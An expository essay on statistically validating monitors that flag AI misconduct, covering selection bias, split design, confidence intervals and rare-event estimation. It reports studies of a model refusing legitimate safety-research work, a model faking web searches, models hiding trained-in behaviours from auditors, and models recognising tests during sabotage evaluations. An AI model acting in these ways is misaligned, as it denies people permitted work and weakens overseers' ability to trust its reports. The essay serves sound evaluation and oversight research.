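Here θ is the true quality, f(y; θ) is the usual probability of the data y, p(y) is the chance that someone reports a result with those data, and φ(θ) is the overall chance of a report when the true quality is θ. Dividing by φ(θ) removes any credit a monitor gets merely because its result was reported.

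Whether a Bayesian should make this adjustment depends on how the selection worked. In Yekutieli's example, students' true abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An exam measures ability with an error of the same standard deviation, and a college admits students who score above zero. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should estimate the student's ability as 0.5, with no adjustment for selection. Selection has removed many weak students from the class, which exactly offsets the lucky scores among those who remain.

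Now suppose every student resits the exam until they score above zero, and a teacher sees only that score. This gives the same probabilities as Yekutieli's second case. The teacher still sees weak students, who needed more attempts, so a score of 1 now indicates an ability of only 0.10. The developer is like the professor when it picks from a pool of different monitors whose range of quality it knows. It would be like the teacher if it ran one monitor on new samples until it passed on one.

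Senn gives another case in which even a Bayesian must adjust. Someone takes 200 measurements of one treatment, divides them into ten batches of 20, and reports only the best batch. If a developer reported a monitor's scores this way, a monitor that catches 60% of transcripts would appear to catch about 76%. The other nine batches contain information about the same monitor, so leaving them out misleads readers whatever their prior.

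### Listed candidates and open-ended search

Selecting from a list of K candidates can raise the chance of a false pass at most K-fold. The winner can pass falsely only if at least one bad candidate passes, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the individual chances. For 20 monitors, the limit is 20 × 2.5%, or 50%. With independent errors the chance is 40%, because two or more bad monitors sometimes pass together, and it is usually lower if the monitors tend to catch the same transcripts. The limit doesn't depend on how the developer chose from the list.

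A stricter pass mark can offset the extra risk of picking the best of many candidates. A bad monitor catches at least 75 of 100 transcripts only 0.12% of the time, so the best of 20 bad monitors does so at most 2.4% of the time. A pass at this mark again favors a good monitor by nearly 40 to 1, but a good monitor now fails about 9% of the time. At the original mark of 70, the upper bound on the chance that the best bad monitor passes reaches 100% at about 41 candidates, so it no longer limits the risk.

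Open-ended search has no useful K. In an extreme case, an engineer could take a distinctive phrase from each of the 100 transcripts and instruct the monitor to flag any transcript containing one of them. The monitor would catch all 100 and possibly nothing else. It would be certain to get a perfect score whether or not it could catch new misconduct, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. Raising the pass mark wouldn't help, because a perfect score would still pass.

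Real engineers do something less blatant, and nobody knows where their results on transcripts they have already used fall between 1 to 1 and 40 to 1. A pass on fresh transcripts is still worth 40 to 1, provided that the developer submits one finished monitor and reports the result either way.

### What rebuilt test sets have found

Machine-learning researchers have measured the effect of reuse by collecting new versions of old tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two test sets that developers had used for years to compare image-recognition models. The researchers followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could and ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the originals, and 11 to 14 points lower on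 the new ImageNet images.

The pattern of results suggests that severe overfitting did not cause these drops. The models stayed in nearly the same order, and a one-point improvement on the old test went with an improvement of more than one point on the new one. If developers had been fitting their models to the old images, the gains should have been smaller on the new test. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the images whose labels human raters agreed on most, accuracy on the new ImageNet set was about 2 points higher than on the original.

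Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a further cause of the drop in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. To match the difficulty of the old images, the ImageNet researchers had chosen new ones partly by how often raters agreed with the label. Each image had only a few raters, so some images qualified by luck and were harder than they seemed, a winner's curse in the choice of test cases. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. On that estimate, reuse could account for at most about a third of the drop, and other differences between the image sets may explain some of what remains.

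*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private test scores in more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best prediction model. Entrants could check their models repeatedly against the public test set, while the private set decided the final ranking. In most contests both sets came from the same collection, so harder cases in the private set were a less likely explanation for any gap between the scores. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants had adapted their models to the public scores.

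With language models, another problem is that the test questions and answers may be in the training data. To check for this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new grade-school maths problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They matched their set, GSM1k, to the GSM8K benchmark on features such as the number of solution steps and how often people solved the problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but many of the strongest showed almost no drop.

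Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that some had partly memorised the benchmark, though the correlation does not show how much of each drop memorisation caused. Because the two sets of problems were matched, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Leaked questions would inflate a score even if a developer had tested only one model.

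*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) avoids leaks by testing models on maths competitions soon after the problems become public. It found strong signs that models had seen problems from AIME 2024, an American contest, during training. The best models still did well on harder contests from 2025. Competitions vary in difficulty from year to year, so the difference in scores between an old contest and a new one does not directly measure leakage, and it is even weaker evidence about selection.

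The reassuring results on reuse come mostly from large tests. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the standard error for a model with 75% accuracy is about 0.2 points. By the formula for equally good candidates, the best score among 10,000 such models would overstate that model's accuracy by less than one point. On the developer's 200 transcripts, the best of 20 candidates could gain 5 points from luck.

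If the winner's catch rate falls on fresh transcripts, the developer faces the same question as the ImageNet researchers. It can investigate the cause by running all 20 monitors on the fresh transcripts. Suppose the winner drops from 90.7% to 85.1%, while the average of all 20 drops from 80% to 77%. The average includes every monitor, so choosing a winner cannot have inflated it, and its 3-point drop suggests that the fresh transcripts are harder. If harder transcripts affect all the monitors about equally, the winner's remaining 2.6-point drop would come from having selected it for its high score. But with 100 fresh transcripts, sampling error in the winner's score alone would be more than 3 points, so the developer could not be confident how much of the drop came from each cause.

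## What has to be new: the test cases, the scenarios, the models or the deployment?

A monitor can pass a test on unused transcripts and still miss much of what a new agent does wrong. If those transcripts come from the same 8 models doing the same kinds of task, passing shows only that the monitor works on those models and kinds of task. A random split always has this limit, because shuffling the 200 transcripts before dividing them makes the two halves similar, and any behavior peculiar to the 8 models appears in both.

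The unit of splitting determines what can differ between the halves. For example, the developer could keep together all transcripts from the same scenario, which is one task with its instructions and tools. The table lists five things that could be new in the validation cases.

| What is new | What a good score supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The monitor works on further runs of the same models in the same scenarios | It may rely on details of those scenarios |
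| Scenarios | It works when the same models do other tasks | It may rely on how those models write |
| Models | It works on other models of a similar kind | Later models may misbehave differently |
| Period | It kept working through past changes in models, tools and users | The next change may be larger |
| Deployment | It works on real traffic in that deployment | Another deployment may differ |

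A developer can combine these splits, but doing so leaves few transcripts for each purpose. Suppose all eight models misbehaved in the same set of scenarios, and the developer chooses a monitor using four of the models and half of the scenarios. Selection then uses about 50 transcripts, and another 50 or so show new models in new scenarios. The remaining 100 share either a model or a scenario with the selection cases, so they cannot test the monitor on both a new model and a new scenario.

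### Patients, eyes and hospitals

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for longer. They call a check internal if it rearranges one dataset, and external if it tests a model on another population or setting. Cross-validation is internal no matter how many rounds it has.

Baygin and colleagues explain the difference with brain recordings, which researchers often cut into short pieces. A random split puts pieces of the same person's recording on both sides, so a model can score well partly by recognising the person. The score then measures how well the model does on new pieces from known people, but a clinic needs to know how well it does on new people. The same problem arises when a patient's two eyes are on opposite sides of the split. It also arises when data from the same hospitals is on both sides, because the test then cannot show how the model would do in a new hospital.

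Their guide compares flawed and corrected designs in eight scenarios, including related records and data from mixed hospitals. Seven scenarios use fixed counts of right and wrong answers, and the eighth simulates repeated studies. All eight are teaching examples that show how a wrong split can mislead, so they don't measure how misleading one usually is.

Repeating a wrong split doesn't fix it. Repeated cross-validation on pieces of recordings may give almost the same score every time, because data from each person remains in both the training and test data. Holding out one piece at a time has the same fault, since the rest of that person's recording stays in the training data. Holding out all of one person's data at a time removes this overlap.

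The 70-gene breast cancer test discussed earlier shows why doctors want external evidence. Later studies found a much lower relative risk than its 19 held-out patients had suggested. Chance in such a small sample probably explains some of the drop, and differences between the groups of women may explain some of the rest. A single external study can also mislead, because outcomes at one new hospital may be unusually easy or hard to predict. Researchers can hold out each hospital in turn, but Baygin and colleagues warn that the result is very uncertain when there are few hospitals.

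Steyerberg's advice to examine how performance varies between medical practices also applies to monitors. The developer could report the winning monitor's catch rate for each of the 8 models separately. A monitor that catches 85% of every model's bad transcripts is a safer choice for a new model than one that catches 97% from six models and 49% from the other two, although both average 85%.

### Half the transcripts or half the models

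The 20 monitors need no training, so they can't memorise the 8 models as a trained classifier could. But choosing among them can still favour a monitor that happens to suit those models.

Suppose each model supplied 25 of the 200 transcripts, and a monitor's catch rate varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 8 points. The monitors' average catch rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, as before, and their errors are independent. A monitor that suits the 8 models by luck will do well on the 100 transcripts used for selection. Under a random split it will do well on the held-out 100 for the same reason, so the held-out score repeats part of the luck:

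overstatement for new models = (t²/m)/√(s² + t²/m + e²) × κ

Here t is the 8-point variation between models, m is the number of models that appear on both sides, s is the 5-point spread between monitors, and e is the 4-point standard error on 100 transcripts. The result is 8/7 × 1.87, or 2.1 points.

| Held-out set | Winner's true average on new models | Average held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random transcripts from all 8 models | 86.7% | 88.8% |
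| All 100 transcripts from 4 of the models | 86.2% | 86.2% |

Holding out four models removes the bias but lowers the quality of the chosen monitor by half a point. It also raises the standard error of the score from about 3 points to about 5, because 100 transcripts from only four models provide less information about models in general than 100 independent transcripts would.

Even if we knew the monitor's average across models exactly, we would not know how it will do on the new agent, which is a single model. If a monitor truly averages 86.2% and varies by 8 points between models, it will fall below the 80% bar on about 22% of new models.

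The right split depends on what the developer is about to release. If the new agent is a small update to one of the 8 models, held-out transcripts from that model may be the best guide to the new agent's behaviour. If it is a new design, holding out whole models is closer to the real situation. If the 8 models are successive versions of two designs, the developer should keep all versions of a design on the same side of the split, since putting version 3 on one side and version 4 on the other would test very little.

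### New tests from the same generator

A developer short of scenarios can generate more, but new scenarios from one generator may resemble the old ones in ways that matter. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, validates an index of whether an AI agent is ready for release in this way. The index combines four scores from 0 to 100, for the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. With equal weights, it is their geometric mean:

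index = (behaviour × context × compliance × governance)^(1/4)

One low score therefore pulls the index down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 90, 90, 90 and 40 give an index of about 73, compared with an average of 77.5. Some faults, such as a prohibited use, also cap the index below the level needed for approval.

Bousetouane tested whether agents with lower index values failed more often on unseen traps (test situations designed to make an agent misbehave). The agents covered two fields (healthcare and finance), three levels of capability and two context conditions. Bousetouane reports that the index carried information about failures on these traps.

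But those traps came from ProofAgent Harness, the same software that measures behaviour for the index. If the software tends to word its manipulation attempts in a particular way, an agent that resists this wording will do well on both sets. The test also compared agents with different context conditions, and because context quality is part of the index, these agents are easier to rank than similar ones would be. The result supports a claim about more traps from ProofAgent Harness, but doesn't show that the index predicts failures in a hospital or a bank. Bousetouane is also affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, so a test with somebody else's traps would be more convincing.

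### Choosing a held-out benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set a stricter test. They had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents improved their methods using three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them for validation.

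A held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the other benchmarks, because one kind of failure can have several causes. For example, a model might lie because it is under pressure or because somebody told it to, and fixing one problem may not fix the other. The held-out benchmark also had to differ from the others in at least one of the following ways.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
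| Scenario | For power seeking, text-adventure games from the same benchmark that the agents had not used |
| Domain | For hallucination, a different dataset that tests whether summaries match their sources |
| Format | For prompt injection, tasks in which the model uses tools |

Six of the ten held-out benchmarks changed the domain, two changed only the scenario, and two changed both domain and format. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. This is better evidence than new traps from a single generator, because most of the held-out benchmarks came from other datasets. But beating an untrained model is a weak test, and it doesn't show that a method kept all of its gain from the original benchmarks.

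Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods for each behaviour. This made those benchmarks selection data for the chosen methods, so the researchers needed another test. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a situation and plays the user over several turns, while a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every behaviour and length of conversation. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

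These Petri tests share no scenarios or format with the benchmarks, but they target the same mechanisms. A method that passed them might still fail to reduce lying on instruction. In a separate experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agents used Petri scores to improve their methods. Because Petri was part of selection there, those scores are weaker evidence than the small models' scores.

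The study also found that methods did not generalise when the agents had improved them against only one benchmark. Likewise, a monitor that performs best on the selection half of the developer's data is more likely to work in new scenarios if that half contains transcripts from many scenarios rather than a hundred runs of the same task.

### Whether the ranking holds

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose judging evaluations of AI agents by predictive validity, the correlation between how agents rank on the original cases and on new ones. They measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They work with a benchmark in which agents help maintain industrial equipment, and suggest testing it against three kinds of change.

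The mildest test splits the scenarios at random. Patel and colleagues consider a good result on this test uninformative and a bad one damning. A harder test ranks the agents on all but one type of task and checks whether the order holds on the type left out, for example by ranking them on chillers and testing them on hydraulic pumps. The third test rewrites each task without changing its meaning, by paraphrasing it, renaming "Chiller 6", shifting the dates or adding irrelevant details. Patel and colleagues call this the strongest change, although a task about a renamed chiller is arguably closer to the original than a task about a pump.

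They ran no new experiments. Their main evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, whose organisers compared public scores with scores on a hidden evaluation. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. They also cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks, where rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

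Noise alone can push a correlation below 0.85, the level under which Patel and colleagues count it as support for their view that rankings do not carry over. In the example with 8-point differences between models, the 20 monitors' scores on two random halves of the 200 transcripts would have an ordinary correlation of 33/49, or 0.67, though nothing about the cases has changed. If the halves contained different models, the correlation would be 25/57, or 0.44. New models account only for the fall from 0.67 to 0.44, not for the whole gap below 0.85. With only 20 monitors, each estimate could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2, so one comparison might not reveal this difference. In the planning track, the 20 teams shared 8 distinct public scores, which also makes a ranking unstable.

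A correlation describes a whole ranking, so Patel and colleagues also sketch a score for a single agent:

score = α × average result − β × instability of rank − γ × spread of results

The instability term measures how much the agent's rank changes across the three tests, and the last term measures how much its results differ between scenarios. The weights α, β and γ have not yet been set, and the score has not yet been tested to see whether it predicts performance better than a plain average.

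Good predictive validity would help the developer choose a monitor but would not show that the monitor meets the 80% threshold. In the planning track, the teams' ranking partly carried over to the hidden evaluation, but their average score was 11.3 points lower.

### Auditing tools on unfamiliar model organisms

Researchers who build tools for finding hidden faults in AI models usually test those tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They then need to know whether a tool that works on some organisms also works on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to study this. The models cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests.

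The researchers trained four models to have each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. In each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other against confessing. An AI investigator then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

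Without extra tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many prompts for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where the success rate was over 80%. The hardest models were those trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. On these, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and none helped by more than 2.1 points.

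The table shows the average effect of five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confessing | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

A researcher who validated these tools only on the type of model in the first row would recommend them, even though they make audits of the other types no better or slightly worse. Holding out some models of the same type would not reveal the mistake, so the data also has to be split by training method.

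Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing their tools. These covered six behaviours and both sources, but all had the weaker training against confessing. The drop on the other models could therefore come partly from tuning the tools on easier targets. The overall success rates also appear to include the development models, which may make the tools look slightly better than they are.

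Other tools failed because the investigator missed their clues or did not use them. During development, the researchers checked whether a tool's output contained useful clues, because running the full investigator for every design would have cost too much. But when a model was hiding a habit of cheating on coding tests, one tool for reading internal activity pointed to competitive programming problems, and the investigator still missed the cheating because it asked generic questions about code. When investigators had the simple version of text completion, they never used it in two-thirds of runs. A developer could have the same problem if it validates a monitor's flags but not what reviewers do with them.

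All 56 models in the main results started from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers introduced every fault deliberately. A fault that emerges from ordinary training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types of model, since nobody knows which type most resembles future systems.

### Damaged organisms

The training that creates a model organism can also damage it in ways that change audit results. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Some could no longer explain their answers when asked and gave only "yes" or "no". If an auditor learns nothing by asking such a model for its reasons, that result is weak evidence of how well the same question would work on an undamaged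 model.

Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This restored much of their general ability. It also changed how well one of nine auditing tools worked: the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversational ability had recovered most. In a second set of 19 organisms, it also worked better on models with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

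The pattern was less simple in a third set of models, which Wang and colleagues trained to show bias in medical questions. Among models with a racial bias, a similar tool uncovered more about the bias in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it uncovered less in those that conversed better (−0.40). A developer therefore can't apply one fixed correction for damage. The evidence is also only correlational, so differences in training may explain both the models' abilities and the tools' success.

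Wang and colleagues suggest making organisms more realistic by averaging their weights with those of the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

In one organism with an age bias, setting q at 0.8 kept the bias at full strength. Lower values brought the model's other abilities closer to the original's, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too weak. Making an organism realistic by these measures removes one reason a tool might succeed or fail only on organisms, though it doesn't guarantee that the organism's fault resembles a natural one.

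### Later models

The developer will use its monitor on a model that isn't in its data. It can imitate this by sorting the 8 models by date, then using the older ones to choose a monitor and the newest to validate it. Picking four models at random would be less realistic, because a recent model could end up in selection and an older one in validation.

Chen and colleagues propose the same arrangement for a system that would forecast new kinds of misbehaviour, though they have not built it. The system would learn to predict the failures of each generation of models from information available about the previous one. A split by date also tests only changes that have already happened. If the new agent is the first to work for days without supervision, none of the 8 earlier models can show how the monitor handles that.

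Splitting transcripts by date also mixes several changes together, since newer transcripts may come from different tools, users and reviewers as well as a newer model. A drop in the catch rate would be a reason for caution, but running the newest models on old tasks would be a better way to find the cause.

### Test transcripts and real use

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research and whether the models could tell that they were in a test. They built a simulated version of Claude Code, a programming assistant, on top of Petri, and compared the test transcripts with records of their own staff at the UK AI Security Institute using the real Claude Code.

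A test can look artificial because of its task or because of its environment, such as implausible replies from a simulated tool. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues summarised the tasks in the real records and reran them in the simulation. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test.

On these ordinary tasks, the best of the three Claude models tested told real transcripts from simulated ones with 62% accuracy, and the other two did worse than chance. This suggests the simulated environment was fairly convincing. It may still have differed from the real one, because accuracy well below 50% would mean that a model could tell the transcripts apart but had reversed the labels. Differences in writing style may also have affected the results, because all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judging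 model produced its own simulated ones.

The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, and the models often cited the sensitive, high-stakes task as the reason. Better simulation can't fully solve this, because staff had rarely, if ever, given the real assistant such tasks. Souly and colleagues add that a model given the same tasks in real use might also suspect a test, so its behaviour in the evaluation could still be a fair guide to how it would behave in real use.

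The study also included GPT-5, and human reviewers found no real sabotage by any of the four models. The scenarios cover only part of what such a model might do, and a model could behave well because it suspects it is being tested. All four models date from 2025, and Souly and colleagues expect more capable ones to recognise tests more easily.

One behaviour from the simulation also appeared in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the simulation, and it twice refused to help the institute's staff with their own work, once when asked to format text for the study itself. Two cases are too few to show that the refusal rates match, but they are evidence that the behaviour was not just a product of the simulation.

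The developer could run the same kind of comparison on ordinary transcripts, using real traffic from a limited release. If a model can easily tell the real transcripts from the test transcripts, the developer should find out which differences it relies on before trusting the monitor's catch rates on the tests. Passing this check would not validate the monitor, because realistic test transcripts may still contain the wrong kinds of misconduct.

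The rest of the system also has to match. Vishwarupe and colleagues write an AI system's behaviour as a function of three things:

behaviour = f(model, scaffolding, context)

Scaffolding means the prompts, memory and tools around the model, and context includes its users and overseers. In a test with 180 transcripts, three models received the same instructions to help users check the models' answers. The instructions raised one model to the top score for helping users do this and had no measurable effect on another. A developer that validates its monitor on an agent with certain instructions therefore cannot assume that the same instructions will make another agent equally easy to monitor.

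A limited release would show how many false alarms the monitor raises in real use. It would be much less informative about the catch rate, because someone would have to read the unflagged transcripts to find the bad ones, and nearly all of them will be harmless. Replaying past incidents, as OpenAI did, gives the developer real environments with known misconduct. But those incidents had already come to light, so they may be easier to catch than ones nobody noticed.

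## How many cases does validation need, and can its result change the decision?

Transcripts from a new model or a real deployment are hard to get, so a developer needs to know how few are enough for validation. The answer depends partly on statistics and partly on what the developer would do differently after seeing the result.

### The interval around a catch rate

Suppose the chosen monitor catches 82 of 100 held-out transcripts. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 74.5% to 89.5%, so a monitor whose true catch rate is well below or well above the 80% bar could easily produce this score.

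Even this interval is slightly too narrow. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

The problem is worse near 0% and 100%. *Your AI Eval Isn’t a Test. It’s a Measurement* (2026), a practitioner's guide, gives the example of a system that answers 47 of 50 questions correctly. The usual interval for that score runs from 87.4% to an impossible 100.6%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

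centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. The formula gives 83.8% to 97.9% for 47 out of 50, and 73.3% to 88.3% for the monitor that caught 82 out of 100.

A developer who wants strong evidence that a monitor meets the 80% bar therefore has to require a score above 80%. The developer could set the pass mark so that a monitor with a true rate of exactly 80% would pass at most 5% of the time. On 100 transcripts, a monitor would then have to catch at least 87 to pass. Good monitors will sometimes fail at that mark. The monitor chosen on half the data, which has a true rate of 87.3%, would pass only about 60% of the time.

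Statisticians call the chance that a good candidate passes the power of the test. For a power of 80%, the developer needs roughly this many independent transcripts:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.8))²

| True catch rate (p) | Transcripts needed to show that it exceeds 80% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 88% | 136 |
| 85% | 370 |
| 82% | 2,400 |

A hundred transcripts can be enough to confirm that an excellent monitor meets the bar, but no realistic number will confirm it for a monitor that barely meets it.

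### Flawless results and the rule of three

If a monitor misses nothing, the usual confidence interval for its miss rate has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. A better upper bound is the miss rate that would produce no misses 5% of the time. For a miss rate q and n cases, the chance of no misses is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A monitor that catches all 100 transcripts in a test could still miss about 3% of similar ones.

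To show a catch rate of at least 99%, the developer needs 299 cases without a miss, or 473 with one miss. Its 200 transcripts could show only 98.5%, even without a miss. Very good monitors will often fail this test. One that truly catches 99.5% of cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 without a miss, and one that catches 99.9% has a 74% chance.

### Transcripts from the same few models

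These calculations assume independent transcripts, but a monitor that misses one transcript from a model is more likely to miss others from the same model. With equal numbers from each model, the effective sample size is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of transcripts per model, and r is the correlation between the results for two transcripts from the same model. With 25 transcripts from each of 8 models and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 5.8, so the 200 transcripts give about as much information as 34 independent ones. The standard error at an 80% catch rate rises from 2.8 percentage points to 6.8.

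| How the 200 transcripts are spread | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 from each of 8 models | 34 | 6.8 points |
| 10 from each of 20 models | 71 | 4.7 |
| 5 from each of 40 models | 111 | 3.8 |
| 1 from each of 200 models | 200 | 2.8 |

More transcripts from the same 8 models would hardly help. Doubling the total to 400 raises the effective sample size from 34 to 37, and it can never exceed 40. These figures depend heavily on the correlation. At 0.2, the monitor's catch rate would vary between models by about 18 points. The 8-point variation in the earlier examples corresponds to a correlation of only 0.04, which would give the 200 transcripts an effective sample size of about 102.

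The developer can allow for this by using a clustered standard error, which adds a term for each pair of transcripts from the same model to account for any tendency to err together. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites work by Miller in which clustered standard errors were more than three times the naive ones when a test sampled the same questions repeatedly.

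But Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also give intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce, and eight models are few enough for this to matter. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate worked at every sample size. If the monitor has no misses, the developer also cannot estimate how misses cluster.

### Rare misconduct in ordinary traffic

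Validating on a random sample of real traffic would avoid the artificial mix of cases in a test set, but the sample must be very large if bad transcripts are rare. If 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 10,000 will contain one bad transcript on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The developer would need about a million transcripts to get 100 bad ones, and would then have to find those 100 among the million.

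Checking only the flagged transcripts would be much quicker but would never reveal a bad transcript the monitor missed. If the monitor catches 90% of bad transcripts, only about 1 in 100,000 unflagged transcripts is bad, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has about a 1% chance of finding a bad one.

The rarity of bad transcripts also affects how often a flag is right. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of bad transcripts and flags 1% of ordinary ones. In a million transcripts, 100 of them bad, it flags 90 bad ones and 9,999 ordinary ones, so about 0.9% of its flags are right. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, about 99% of its flags would be right.

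| Share of transcripts that are bad | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

A monitor with so many false alarms can still be useful. Reviewers would read about 112 flagged transcripts for each bad one they found, instead of 10,000 without the monitor. But shutting down the agent at every flag would nearly always be a mistake. For half of the flags to be right, the monitor could flag only about 0.009% of ordinary transcripts. By the rule of three, showing a false-alarm rate that low would take about 33,000 ordinary transcripts with no false alarms.

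A detector built at OpenAI has the same problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked a model to tell test conversations from real ones. It recognised at least 98.9% of the conversations from each kind of traditional test but also labelled 5.38% of real traffic as tests. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, fewer than 2% of the conversations it labelled as tests would actually be tests.

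### Estimating failures too rare to observe

To interpret a monitor's flags, a developer needs to know how often the AI misbehaves. Williams and colleagues estimated such rates before a new model's release by having the model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. Automated graders then counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates the same graders later found in real use.

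The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A larger sample from the same simulation would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected that part of the error.

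Sample size still limits what simulation can find. The researchers set their threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, the rate the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

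Importance sampling can measure rarer events by making them more common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated risk = average of (harmful × probability under original model / probability under altered model)

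A harmful answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. Each score is then divided by how many times as often the altered model gives that answer as the original does, so a harmful answer given 100 times as often counts for one hundredth. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from ordinary sampling, and could measure risks of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

Such low risks are common even when a model appears safe. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once using its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. But Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to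 the risk of another.

Extrapolating from a small set of test queries can estimate rare risks without an altered model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each test query produces a given bad behaviour. They fitted a line to the ten highest-risk queries, on a transformed scale, to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so it can account for a larger number of queries but not for distribution shift.

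In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare responses in stages. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, three stages reach events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. They measured very long and repetitive responses with as few as 200 evaluations. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

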